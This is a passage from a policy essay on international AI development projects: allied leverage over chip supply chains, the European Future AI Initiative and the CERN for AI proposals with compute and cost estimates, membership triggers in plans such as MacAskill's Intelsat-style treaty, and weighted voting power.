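So Taiwan has the most leverage of any ally, but MacAskill's founding bloc doesn't include it. Taiwan has also been making concessions to Washington. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. slashes Taiwan tariffs in new semiconductor trade deal* describes a January 2026 agreement in which the United States lowered its tariffs and Taiwan committed at least $250 billion of direct investment in the United States, plus another $250 billion in credit guarantees. NIST credits that deal for TSMC's latest $100 billion investment in Arizona. TSMC emphasised demand from its American customers as well as government support, so tariffs may not be the whole explanation. Each factory that opens in Arizona makes it a little easier for the United States to manage without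 Taiwan.

The Netherlands has a similar advantage. ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet machines, the most advanced tools for printing chips. But the Dutch government has spent much of 2026 resisting American demands. The US commerce secretary confronted ASML executives with a suspicion that one of these machines was operating in China (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). Congress is also considering the MATCH Act, which would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chip-making tools in China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). If they didn't, the US Commerce Department would have to impose its own controls on their equipment.

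The Dutch trade minister told parliament on 26 November that the country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, cites Reuters as reporting that if the bill passed, the Dutch would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU. This is resistance, but it falls far short of cutting off American supplies. A cut-off would also be expensive for the Dutch, since AI demand drove ASML's record third-quarter sales of €11.7 billion.

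Belfield raises a more basic doubt, which is that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States to defend them against China. If Washington threatened to withdraw that protection, they would have to defend themselves or rely on Britain or France to extend their nuclear deterrents, and Belfield finds both doubtful. Belfield still thinks the allies have some leverage, because they could try to build a rival project and would at least slow the American one. The events of 2026 fit this modest view fairly well. The allies can delay the American project and make it more expensive, which may be enough to win them consultation and good access, but I wouldn't expect it to win them a veto if Washington strongly opposed one.

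### If leaders expect very rapid progress

MacAskill thinks the bargain would change if political leaders came to expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement. His examples are a 100,000-fold gain in the efficiency of AI software within a year and an economy that doubles in size every year. Washington would then care less about sharing costs, and the allies would have so much to fear from being excluded that their threats would become more believable. He suggests that advocates could make a joint project more likely by telling political leaders that such an explosion is possible.

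Fear would make the allies more willing to use their leverage, but rapid progress could also make that leverage less effective. Withholding chipmaking machines or new chips would not affect the chips already in American data centres. Forethought acknowledges that the dependence on TSMC and ASML could end once the United States owns enough chips to develop AGI. A huge gain in software efficiency would bring that point closer, because the same chips would do far more work. An embargo that takes years to have an effect would be of little use in a contest that might last months. The allies therefore have a strong reason to bargain early, while many leaders still think of AI as something like electricity.

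MacAskill has since become less sure that an international project is desirable. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI safe.

### More members and more leaks

Each additional government brings more people who could steal or leak secrets. Belfield mentions Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who was perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project. Fuchs joined through an ally, which is what an American security official would worry about. But several other atomic spies were Americans, so a purely national project would have leaked secrets too.

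Belfield's main reply is that the United States already shares very sensitive material with its allies. It exchanges military intelligence and develops technology with NATO members and its partners in AUKUS, a security pact with Australia and the UK. It shares even more with the Five Eyes. These allies have all convinced the US government that they can protect what they receive.

These arrangements show that the United States will accept the risk for some partners, but not how often secrets escape. The precedent is weakest for the founders that MacAskill includes for their chips. Of the three groups, the Netherlands and Germany belong only to NATO, and Japan and South Korea belong to none. AUKUS adds no further countries, since both of its other members already belong to the Five Eyes. Forethought suggests limiting membership to the Five Eyes, or giving a few founders full access to the technology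 and everyone else less. American law might still restrict what full members receive. US restrictions on arms exports made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military satellite programmes.

Strict security would also conflict with the aim of recruiting foreign talent. Belfield notes that many secure government sites employ only citizens, sometimes only people born in the country, and reject anyone whose close relatives could be threatened by a hostile state. Staff may have to work in cramped, windowless rooms without their own phones, and ask permission to travel to conferences. A joint project would need exceptions to the citizenship rules, and the other conditions could still drive researchers away.

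Belfield's plan to keep the clusters on American soil, under US security agencies, would reduce the number of places where a leak could start. It would also leave the allies dependent on American officials for much of their information about a project they were helping to fund.

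## Projects founded without the United States

Allies that join an American-led project help pay for data centres they don't control. Middle powers could instead build frontier models with one another, but none have done so yet. The closest attempt is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which seven European governments launched in Paris on 2 December 2026, but it has far less money than a frontier project would probably need.

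### Dependency or weakness

The Oxford blueprint begins its case for a partnership with the risks of depending on American or Chinese AI. Abecassis and colleagues warn that the supplier could copy a country's data, withhold the best models, raise prices or cut off the service. Governments have particular reason to worry because citizens can't choose a different tax office the way a company can change suppliers. But a country that avoids foreign systems risks economic and military weakness.

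*An Airbus for AI* (2025), by the Public AI Network, compared ways for a country to get frontier AI. Abecassis and colleagues later adapted the comparison and added a multinational partnership as an option.

| Option | Distance from the frontier | Control over access | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy access to closed models | Several months behind | The supplier can refuse or restrict service | Low at first, with lasting dependence |
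| Adopt open models | More than six months behind | Less foreign dependence, but some remains | Low |
| Back a national champion | Behind, because each country works separately | Partial, and the company may need foreign owners | High, with duplicated data centres |
| Form a multinational partnership | Could reach it by pooling resources and choosing its research well | Guaranteed access under joint governance | Shared |

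The comparison is a little unfair. Countries already do the first three things, so their faults are well known, while the partnership is still only a plan and its entries list hoped-for results.

Open models are the most serious competition, because anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. Abecassis and colleagues concede that some of these models were only three months behind in certain capabilities, and a government might accept that delay to save billions. They reply that licences can forbid important uses, as Meta's does for most military work. They also expect security agencies to stop companies from releasing models that would make dangerous weapons easier to build. A country could keep using a model it had already downloaded, but it would have no right to the next one. If AI systems start to do much of the work of AI research, the gap between the two models could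 grow quickly.

### Chips, researchers and data

The economic case for pooling rests on training, which costs the same whether a model serves one country or ten. Inference costs rise with the number of users, so each country would still have to pay for its own. If a training run costs $6.6 billion, ten governments can split it for $660 million each, and an eleventh would lower every government's share.

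The partners would start with far less AI computing power than the United States. In October 2025, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. China had the equivalent of 231,000. The six G7 members other than the United States had 79,000 between them, about one fourteenth of the American total. Abecassis and colleagues took these counts from a database kept by the research group Epoch AI.

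Even so, 79,000 chips could train a large model. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and 40 per cent of that is a reasonable assumption for a training run. At that rate, the chips would together perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, roughly twelve times Belfield's estimate for GPT-4. But every company and university now using them would have to stop, and the chips are spread across many buildings. Abecassis and colleagues suggest linking data centres across borders for some of the work, although they accept that having the chips in one place would still be an advantage.

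They therefore rely on new construction, including five European "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. That date now looks optimistic, because the EU opened its call for up to seven gigafactories only in July 2026. According to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*, the Commission expects to choose the winners in early 2027, and the sites should be running within 18 months of signing their contracts, so some may not open until the second half of 2028. The EAIF newsletter still gave 2027 as the date the first would begin operating, and reported up to €10 billion of public money and more than €30 billion of total investment. The sites will serve start-ups, researchers and industry, so a joint frontier project would have to compete for time on them or pay for its own site.

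The evidence on researchers is more encouraging. Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar work in or come from countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who left those countries years ago and now work for American companies, so it shows how many leading researchers have ties elsewhere. How many would move is much harder to establish. The blueprint proposes to attract them with good salaries, large computers and a project that is more publicly accountable than a private company. Recruitment could determine whether the project reaches the frontier, since Meta apparently struggled to do so despite having plenty of chips and data, partly because it lacked enough leading researchers.

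Data is probably the smallest obstacle. Most training data is public. The expensive part is material that experts have written, checked or labelled, and the partners could share that cost. Some member governments and companies could also contribute data that American developers don't have.

A project without the United States would still depend on it for hardware. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in a note that access to enough computing power means, in practice, "U.S.-produced GPUs". (GPUs are the chips that do most AI work.) According to eWeek, the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, all American companies, to help supply the gigafactories. Washington could therefore slow the project by restricting exports. The Netherlands could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines in return, but withholding them would reduce the supply of chips to everyone, including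 Europe.

### What it would cost to keep up

Abecassis and colleagues projected the cost of each year's leading training run and leading cluster through 2028. Their 2025 costs are estimates for the Grok 4 training run and the Grok 3 cluster, both from Elon Musk's xAI. For later years, they assume that training costs rise 2.4-fold annually and cluster costs 1.9-fold, in line with past trends.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
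|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.48bn | $1.15bn | $2.8bn | $6.6bn |
| Leading cluster | $3bn | $5.7bn | $10.8bn | $20.6bn |

Each figure covers one run or one cluster, and the training costs leave out salaries. A developer also pays for experiments and failed attempts, and may train several large models in a year. Abecassis and colleagues include Epoch AI's own warning that the method behind the figures has significant limitations.

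Amodei had expected runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, at least four times the blueprint's figure for that year. Belfield estimates that a run in 2028 will cost $1 billion to $10 billion, a range that includes the blueprint's estimate, but thinks a cluster could cost as much as $100 billion by then. Developers seldom publish the cost of their runs, so it is hard to say which forecast for 2026 was closest.

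If the blueprint's trend continued, the leading training run would cost about $38 billion in 2030, while MacAskill expects $1 trillion by the end of the decade. A group of rich middle powers could pay the first amount if it were determined to, but the second is far more than they have ever spent on a joint project. The case for a middle-power project is therefore much stronger if costs rise steadily than if the leading developers start spending on the scale MacAskill expects.

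### The design for a CERN for AI

The Centre for Future Generations proposes a budget and a legal form, both of which the blueprint lacks. Petropoulos and colleagues budget €30 billion to €35 billion for the first three years, most of it paid by the EU, the member countries and large private partners. The institution would also earn money by licensing its technology and renting out spare computing time.

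That budget was large enough when it was proposed in January 2025. On the blueprint's projections, buying the leading cluster each year from 2025 to 2027 would cost about $20 billion, leaving a reasonable amount for staff and research. If the institution began in 2027 and did the same for three years, the clusters alone would cost about $70 billion. It wouldn't necessarily need the largest cluster every year, but a two-year delay makes matching the largest clusters 3.6 times as expensive.

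Petropoulos and colleagues propose the UK, Switzerland and Canada as founders alongside the EU and EEA countries because all three are trusted partners in Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. The founding countries would run the institution through a board of member representatives. One panel of independent experts would check that the research kept to its purpose, and another would review decisions to train larger models or release them. The panels would advise in public, but the member countries would keep final control.

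For the legal form, Petropoulos and colleagues favour a Joint Undertaking, a separate body that the EU can set up to carry out a research programme with partners. Article 187 of the TFEU, one of the EU's two main treaties, provides the legal basis. EuroHPC, which buys and runs Europe's public supercomputers, is a Joint Undertaking. The recommendation follows a preliminary legal comparison that the centre commissioned from The Good Lobby. Petropoulos and colleagues think this form would keep the institution accountable while letting it act more like a start-up than a government department.

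A Joint Undertaking would suit the EU members better than the other founders. EU governments adopt the regulation that creates one, so Britain, Switzerland and Canada would join a body whose basic law they couldn't vote on. An ordinary treaty would treat all the founders alike, though it would probably take longer to negotiate and ratify.

### The European Future AI Initiative

The governments that launched EFAI chose a different legal form and a much smaller group. The French presidency's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) lists the initiators as Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, together with the European Commission. They intend to build an open, non-profit research laboratory.

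The initiative is to start with more than €1 billion. Private partners, including AMD and Schwarz Digits (the technology arm of the German group that owns Lidl), have committed €800 million of it over five years. The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years on public computers. A GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. The governments still have to settle what each will contribute, according to *IA*, an article in Luxembourg's Paperjam.

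The private money comes to €160 million a year, enough to employ 400 researchers and engineers at an average cost of €400,000 each, with nothing left over. That is a lot for a European research laboratory. If a GPU-hour is worth about €2, the public computing time adds around €200 million a year, bringing the whole initiative to roughly €400 million a year. Petropoulos and colleagues wanted at least €10 billion a year for the CERN for AI.

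The founders plan to set EFAI up as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, or EDIC. Three or more EU countries can apply to form one, and the Commission then creates it as a legal entity. The Élysée says the Commission will speed up the approvals. Under EU law, other member states can join an EDIC later, on fair and reasonable terms. The consortium's statutes must set out those terms and the division of votes.

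EFAI already has an advisory committee that includes Piotr Sankowski, head of Poland's IDEAS Research Institute, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). Advisers may influence the research, but the governments and companies that pay for the laboratory will presumably want to decide its budget and leadership.

Early reports disagree about what the laboratory will try to build. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes a joint effort on frontier models that should begin work in the second quarter of 2027. The Élysée presents the research under the heading "Beyond Large Language Models" (large language models are the kind behind today's chatbots). It wants the laboratory to take on projects that would pay off too slowly for venture capitalists and need too much computing power for universities. It also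 hopes the work will keep talented people in Europe and produce new companies.

The laboratory's official description fits a search for new kinds of AI better than an attempt to match the next American model. Such a search could eventually lead to the frontier if a new method turned out to be much better than current ones. But the laboratory could also do excellent research for many years without having a frontier model, and its founders could still fairly call it a success.

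### What 100 million GPU-hours can train

The planned computing time can be turned into FLOP. Assume that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, like an H100, and that training uses 40 per cent of that speed. The rest is mostly time that chips spend waiting for data from memory or from one another. One year's allowance then gives

10⁸ GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

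This is about seven times Belfield's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) but well short of more recent runs. Abecassis and colleagues put the cost of training Grok 4 in 2025 at $480 million. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, that would pay for 240 million GPU-hours, or about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is almost two and a half years of EFAI's allowance. They project that a run in 2026 would cost $1.15 billion. At the same price, that would pay for 575 million GPU-hours, more than EFAI would receive in all five years. These comparisons are rough, since prices vary and newer chips do more work in an hour.

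The real total could be lower because the Élysée gave its figure in GPU hours without specifying the type of GPU. Europe's public supercomputers use several generations of GPUs, including Nvidia's A100, which is about a third as fast as an H100 at this work. If all the hours were on A100s, a year's allowance would be about 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a little over twice the estimate for GPT-4.

EFAI would also use much of its computing time for experiments, as any research laboratory does. The allowance is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously for a year, nearly half of Jupiter, the German supercomputer that Abecassis and colleagues list at 24,000 GPUs. A single large training run works best on one machine, so if the seven governments each offer a few hours on different computers, their researchers could run many small experiments but would struggle to train one large model.

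The allowance is generous by European standards, though. Axner (2026) counted 30,324 GPUs in the EuroHPC network in January, with another 27,104 coming soon. EFAI's share would equal a fifth of that enlarged network. OpenEuroLLM (2025), a European project to build open language models, announced a grant of just over 10 million GPU-hours across four supercomputers. EFAI would receive about ten times that amount every year.

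### Objections to scale, speed and the name

Critics had doubts about Europe's public computers well before EFAI. *Compute for Good*, a 2024 report, argued that they were unlikely to help European companies train frontier models, because the largest technology companies would have more computing power and no single European company would get a large enough share of the public machines. A later policy brief, interface's *The European Union's AI Factories*, examined thirteen of the EU's AI Factories, which combine public supercomputers with user support. It found them suitable for research on medium-sized models but not sufficient to boost commercial AI across the EU. According to Cordova Morey, the largest have around 25,000 advanced processors.

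EFAI could solve the second problem in *Compute for Good* by reserving a large block of time for one laboratory, but it does little about the first. The usual reply is that clever research can make up for a smaller computer. Petropoulos and colleagues pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that did well in early 2025 with relatively few resources. They argued that progress had come to depend less on copying huge amounts of human text and more on training methods that newcomers could still improve. They warned against assuming that the developer with the most money would win.

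That was a reasonable argument against giving up, but events since then haven't supported it much. Nearly two years later, American companies still lead. DeepSeek showed that a smaller developer could get close, but not that it could take the lead and keep it.

EFAI's openness adds another difficulty. If its researchers publish a much better way to build AI, American companies can use it on far larger clusters. Europe would still benefit from the people it had trained and the companies they started, but it wouldn't have the bargaining power that Abecassis and colleagues want from a frontier model. Their blueprint allows secrecy and licensing for this reason, but a non-profit laboratory committed to open science will find it harder to keep a discovery to itself.

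When the German government announced a collaboration with Nvidia in October 2026, Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026), in *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*, called it sensible but no substitute for European control of hardware and software. They thought Europe's best chance of catching up was in specific applications. Hospitals and manufacturers might gain more from reliable AI for their own work than from a European model that came close to the best American one. Abecassis and colleagues also see a market for reliable AI in industries that need to control their tools, but they want it built on frontier models that the multinational partnership owns, because a company that adapts someone else's model still depends on the owner.

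The slow pace of these projects is harder to defend. The CERN for AI proposal came out in January 2025 and the Oxford blueprint that November, while EFAI should start work in 2027. Supporters can cite the blueprint's argument that the preparation would be useful even if the partners never reached the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues think delay is the greater risk because each year makes entry more expensive. This is a good reason to act early, but it also means that a partnership with a slow or underfunded start could end up paying to compete when it can no longer win.

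The comparison to CERN has helped obscure how much money is involved. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called for a CERN-like institution for AI, which Petropoulos and colleagues took to mean a project of €30 billion or more. RAISE, the EU's virtual institute for pooling AI resources in science, is much smaller. Its pilot has a budget of €107 million, about a three-hundredth of €30 billion (Gülen, 2025, *EU launches €107M RAISE virtual institute to accelerate AI-driven science*). The pilot also comes with €600 million of access to the gigafactories. RAISE may be useful to scientists, but it has no shared facility comparable to CERN's accelerators.

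Petropoulos and colleagues invoke CERN for its ambition rather than its research structure. "An Airbus for AI" instead uses the example of a company that has to sell aircraft against an American competitor, which gives governments reason to ask who will buy the product as well as who will pay for the research. A middle-power project would need to answer both questions, since the public money promised so far would not keep it at the frontier.

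## What triggers the admission of new members

Founders of a poorly funded project have a good reason to admit new members, who would bring more money. Founders that are already winning have less reason, so admission then depends heavily on what they promised at the start. In a staged plan, the trigger is the date, event, measurement or vote that moves the plan to its next stage. The published plans use five kinds of trigger. Only some admit countries, while others change who votes or who receives the benefits.

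| Kind of trigger | Plan | Condition | What widens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Intelsat for AGI (MacAskill) | Five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first | Possibly control, under new terms |
| Finance | Intelsat for AGI (MacAskill) | The project sells shares to pay for a training run | Ownership, with votes for governments that buy |
| Performance | Allied Public-Private Partnership (Belfield) | The members judge the pilot a success | Spending and access, then the projects inside the partnership |
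| Vote | CERN for AI (Petropoulos and colleagues) | The members vote for an applicant | Membership, by tiers |
| Lead over rivals | *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner) and the entente (Amodei) | Democracies get ahead | The group of countries that receives benefits |

### Five years after AGI, or 2045

If AGI arrived in 2030, MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought would give the members until 2035 to agree on permanent terms. If AGI arrived in 2040 or later, the deadline would be 2045. The draft obliges the members to negotiate again, but it doesn't require the permanent terms to be more generous to other countries.

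Intelsat's 1964 founding agreement, reproduced in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), included a timetable and set four conditions for the permanent terms. The permanent terms had to follow the original principles, remain open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, protect the members' investments, and give every party a chance to help set general policy.

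| Step | Date in the 1964 agreement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The governing committee reports on permanent terms | By 1 January 1969 | December 1968 |
| The United States convenes a conference | Within three months of the report | 24 February 1969 |
| The permanent terms take effect | 1 January 1970, as a target | February 1973 |

Forethought recounts that the first conference set up a committee to reduce the number of competing proposals. A second conference met in early 1970, and Japan and Australia offered a compromise that a working group turned into a draft. The delegations agreed on a text in May 1971, but it took until December 1972 for two thirds of the members to sign it. The parties had met the deadlines for writing a report and calling a conference, which a single body could do alone, but the third deadline required many governments to agree.

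The interim agreement stayed in force until its replacement took effect, so the delay gave the United States three more years under voting rules that favoured it. In an October 1967 paper, included in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967–1969*, the United States proposed to keep a manager like COMSAT and to let a single member hold up to 50 per cent of the votes, but the permanent terms contained neither provision.

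MacAskill doesn't say what happens if the project's members miss their deadline. If the interim terms continued, as Intelsat's did, the United States would keep its majority. If the treaty lapsed, the members would have no agreed rules for using the models, and half of the project's computing power would be on American soil. Either outcome would be more acceptable to the United States than to its partners.

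### Whether the AI of December 2026 counts as AGI

Under MacAskill's proposed treaty, an expert committee would, if necessary, decide when AI could do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts.

One member could reasonably vote yes. AI agents now finish many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved theorems that had been open for decades. Much of this work costs less than an expert's time. The treaty allows a collection of systems to qualify, so no single model has to do everything, and the word "essentially" allows for some exceptions. This member takes "tasks" to mean work a person can do at a computer. Forethought's earlier report on Intelsat gives that reading some support, because it defines AGI only by "economically relevant cognitive tasks".

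Another member could reply that the treaty's definition doesn't include the word "cognitive". Nursing, plumbing and fruit-picking are economically useful, and robots can do little of this work, let alone do it more cheaply than people. Even in office work, people still steer long projects and check the results, and their time is part of the cost. MacAskill himself calls his definition a much higher bar than the one some people use. This seems the better reading of the text, so the committee should probably vote no.

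If the committee said yes in December 2026, the deadline would be December 2031. If it waited until robots could do nearly all manual work cheaply, and that took until 2040, the deadline would be 2045. The United States would then decide most questions with its 52 per cent of the votes for at least thirteen more years. Those could easily be the years that matter most, because a project whose AI could do all the world's research but not manual work such as plumbing would already have most of the power that the permanent terms are supposed to govern.

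American officials could argue for the later date in good faith, because the text supports them. They might also get to choose the committee that judges the matter. MacAskill's draft for Forethought lists the decisions that need a two-thirds majority, and appointing the committee isn't among them, so a simple majority would presumably be enough. The committee would also depend on the project and its contractors for much of its evidence. The 2045 limit is therefore valuable, because disputes over definitions can't postpone the deadline beyond it.

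A measurable trigger, such as a compute threshold, would leave less to argue about. The same draft forbids members to train models above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission, a limit that inspectors could check. But compute is only a rough guide to what an AI can do, and the project may change the limit as algorithms improve. A fixed date would be simpler still, but if AGI came early, the founders would keep their interim powers for many years after those powers had become decisive.

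### Shares for the next training run

Countries could join MacAskill's project before its permanent terms are set. He reserves 23 per cent of the equity for later investors. Excluding an applicant willing to pay and follow the rules would take a two-thirds majority, so the United States couldn't exclude China with its own votes alone.

But applicants can join only when a stake is for sale. The timing of sales isn't on Forethought's list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently postpone a sale by itself. It would be reluctant to do so while each training run cost far more than the founders wanted to pay. Once the project's AI earned enough to fund the next run, the United States would lose that reason to sell, and nothing in the draft would force it to. If the project sold the whole 23 per cent, later applicants would need to find someone willing to sell or get the treaty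 amended.

Intelsat treated money and membership as separate matters. According to the treaty text published by the UK Foreign Office, any government in the International Telecommunication Union could join on financial conditions set by the governing committee, and existing members' shares shrank to make room. The newcomers' combined original shares could not exceed 17 per cent, which kept the American vote above half.

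Higher costs didn't require new members either. The agreement was based on an assumed system cost of $200 million. The committee could ask for more, but the members had to hold a special conference before total contributions could exceed $300 million. No member had to pay its part of an increase, and those that covered an unpaid part received a larger share. A similar rule in an AI project could concentrate ownership, because only the richest members could afford to keep paying for larger training runs.

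### A successful pilot

Belfield's partnership moves on to a larger cluster if the pilot is "deemed successful", but Belfield doesn't say who would make that judgement. The pilot has to show that the project is feasible and produce a frontier model, on a cluster secure enough to resist spying by other states. Members could check the pilot against these aims, but the aims don't set a threshold for success. If the partnership trained a good model a year after a private company had trained an equally good one, a finance minister might call that a failure, while a defence minister who wanted a supply of AI that no company controlled might be satisfied.

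The US government would probably decide, as it would on most other matters. For a centralised project, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a more independent board of technical experts, whom Congress would authorise to approve or reject the training of new models. Before each new stage, the project would have to make a positive case that continuing was safe. A separate team, with no part in managing the risks, would estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Allies would presumably want their own experts on such a board. Since the board would assess risk, they would also need another way to judge whether they had received the access they paid for.

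If the members made no decision on the next cluster, the partnership would stop growing and companies would keep building frontier models as they do now. The United States would lose least because most of those companies are American, so it could hold out for better terms. Repeated decisions also protect the allies, who can leave before the cost rises tenfold.

The later step of absorbing private and national projects depends on a similar judgement, that the partnership is making satisfactory progress. The US government might want that judgement made early, since absorption would bring American companies' frontier work under a project it led. Those companies would have good reason to dispute the judgement.

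### Sponsors, votes and tiers

In the Centre for Future Generations' proposed CERN for AI, members would vote on each applicant. Under what Petropoulos and colleagues call the champion system, the applicant would deal mainly with its sponsor, so most of the discussion would take place between two countries before the final vote.

Applicants would have to contribute money and meet criteria set in advance by the institution. These might include democracy, human rights and the rule of law, with stricter standards for full members than for partial ones. Petropoulos and colleagues want some founders to come from outside the EU, partly to test the criteria and set a precedent for later applicants. They don't say when or how a partial member could become a full member.

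Changes to the expansion policy could need a supermajority of all the members and another of the founders. Petropoulos and colleagues leave the threshold to the founders' negotiations. If every EU and EEA country joined at the start along with the UK, Switzerland and Canada, there would be 33 founders. With a two-thirds threshold and one vote per country, any 12 of them could block a change, even after 12 more countries had become full members and those 12 founders made up just over a quarter of the membership. The founders' vote is supposed to protect the institution's original purpose, but it would also let a minority keep the entry rules strict.

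Founders might find it convenient to delay full membership, because a new full member brings money but reduces the weight of everyone else's vote. A partial member brings less money but has no vote. The founders could leave countries in the lower tier for a long time without formally rejecting them, since the membership would stay the same if nobody sponsored an applicant or called a vote.

Petropoulos and colleagues want a list of how the institution's rules should change as AI improves. It doesn't cover admissions, though it easily could. For example, the rules could require members to vote on every pending application within six months of AI reaching a specified level of capability.

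### A lead over rivals

Aschenbrenner and Amodei connect wider sharing to a lead over authoritarian countries. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that the free world's survival is at stake in the race to AGI and warns that China is still in it. In a passage that Tegmark quotes, Amodei's condition is "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)". Neither specifies how long the lead must be before sharing has to begin.

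Amodei's proposal also doesn't clearly require the coalition to secure a lead before sharing AI's benefits. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes him as saying that the coalition would pursue military superiority while "at the same time" offering those benefits to its supporters.

Someone would have to measure the lead. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a geopolitics division inside a centralised project to track adversaries' progress. Its staff would know their own models well but would have to estimate a rival's secret ones, and the rival might hide a strong model or exaggerate a weak one. If the leading government employed these staff, its partners would also have reason to doubt their estimates.

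A government that preferred to wait could use almost any estimate of its lead as an excuse. It could argue that sharing is dangerous if the lead is small, or that it no longer needs the support it would get in return if the lead is very large. If nobody ever declared the lead sufficient, the coalition would continue to race, and Tegmark thinks only the machines would win an AGI race between the United States and China.

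No such coalition exists yet to admit new members. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) checked Aschenbrenner's forecasts in May 2026 and found that no coordinated democratic coalition had formed and that export controls had loosened. Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains, has admitted new countries but doesn't give them a share in frontier models.

### Starting with the United States and China

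The halt on superintelligence that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want could last for decades, and it too would begin with a small group. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, start with the two leading rivals. They describe six stages, which they call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation:

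1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. Their governments exchange confidential reports every year and warn each other of major training runs.
3. They negotiate limits on AI development and test ways to verify them.
4. The full agreement takes effect and bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.
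5. The world works on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. It applies the solutions and introduces superintelligence safely.

Other countries could take part well before the full agreement. In the second stage, they could start disclosing their own data centres and large models, using the American and Chinese reports as a template. But no date or measurement triggers the next stage, so each one needs a new decision in both Washington and Beijing.

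Unlike the founders of a project to build AGI, the founders of this agreement would be hurt by a delay in admitting others, because developers in countries outside it could catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, part of the same institute, suggests attracting other countries with access to the coalition's computing clusters. The large economies would do much of the early monitoring, when it is most expensive, so membership would cost less for small countries that joined later.

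The founders have no similar reason to share control. The United States and China would be the only initial members of the Executive Council, which could admit others "as appropriate and necessary". Amendments need the Council's consensus, so either country could probably keep a third country off it. All the parties could attend a review conference every three years and recommend amendments, but the Council wouldn't have to accept them.

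### Who benefits when nobody acts

Under MacAskill's draft and Intelsat's interim agreement, an outsider that accepts the terms is admitted by default. CERN for AI instead requires an applicant to find a sponsor and win enough votes. A country with few allies among the founders would do much better under default admission, provided that the founders couldn't quietly withhold the shares it needed to buy.

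Sharing control automatically is harder than admitting members automatically. Intelsat admitted new members throughout its interim period, but the United States kept its privileges until the members agreed to replace them. An AI treaty could instead set vote shares that would apply after the deadline unless the members agreed on others. The leading country would then lose by delaying, so it would have to bargain. MacAskill doesn't propose such a fallback, and the United States would have an obvious reason to refuse it.

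Several plans have no trigger for admitting countries. Belfield gives none for an ally that missed the founding, and the Oxford blueprint and Amodei's June 2026 essay give none either. MAGIC and the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy don't need one because both are open to every willing country from the start.

Governments have launched the European Future AI Initiative, which is intended to become a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium. If it does, it will have a clearer admission rule than most of these plans. Other EU countries could then join without waiting for a successful pilot or a lead over rivals.

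## Voting shares and majorities

New members gain little from joining a project in which one founder can outvote everyone else. Most of the plans are vague about voting shares, but MacAskill gives exact figures in his plan for Forethought, so readers can work out which countries could pass or block a decision. The answer depends heavily on which shares count towards the total, and he doesn't settle that.

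### Votes, quotas and power

In weighted voting, each member has a number of votes, called its weight. A proposal passes if the members in favour together have enough votes to reach a fixed level, called the quota. A member has a veto if all the others together can't reach the quota. If that member can also reach the quota alone, the others' votes make no difference.

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. Suppose A has 50 votes, B has 49, C has 1, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. A can pass a proposal with the support of either B or C, but B and C together have only 50 votes, so A has a veto. C's support is as useful to A as B's, although B has 49 times as many votes.

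The Banzhaf index, which takes its name from the American lawyer John Banzhaf, puts a number on this. For each member *i*, count the winning groups that would lose if that member left, and call the count *s*ᵢ. With *n* members, the index is

*B*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ ÷ (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ).

In the example, all three winning groups need A. Only the group of A and B needs B, and only the group of A and C needs C. A is needed three times, and B and C once each, so A has 60 per cent of the power and B and C have 20 per cent each.

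The index treats every combination of members as equally likely. In practice, governments' alliances, obligations and rivalries make some combinations more likely than others, so the index describes what the rules allow but can't predict how a vote would go.

### Ordinary and major decisions

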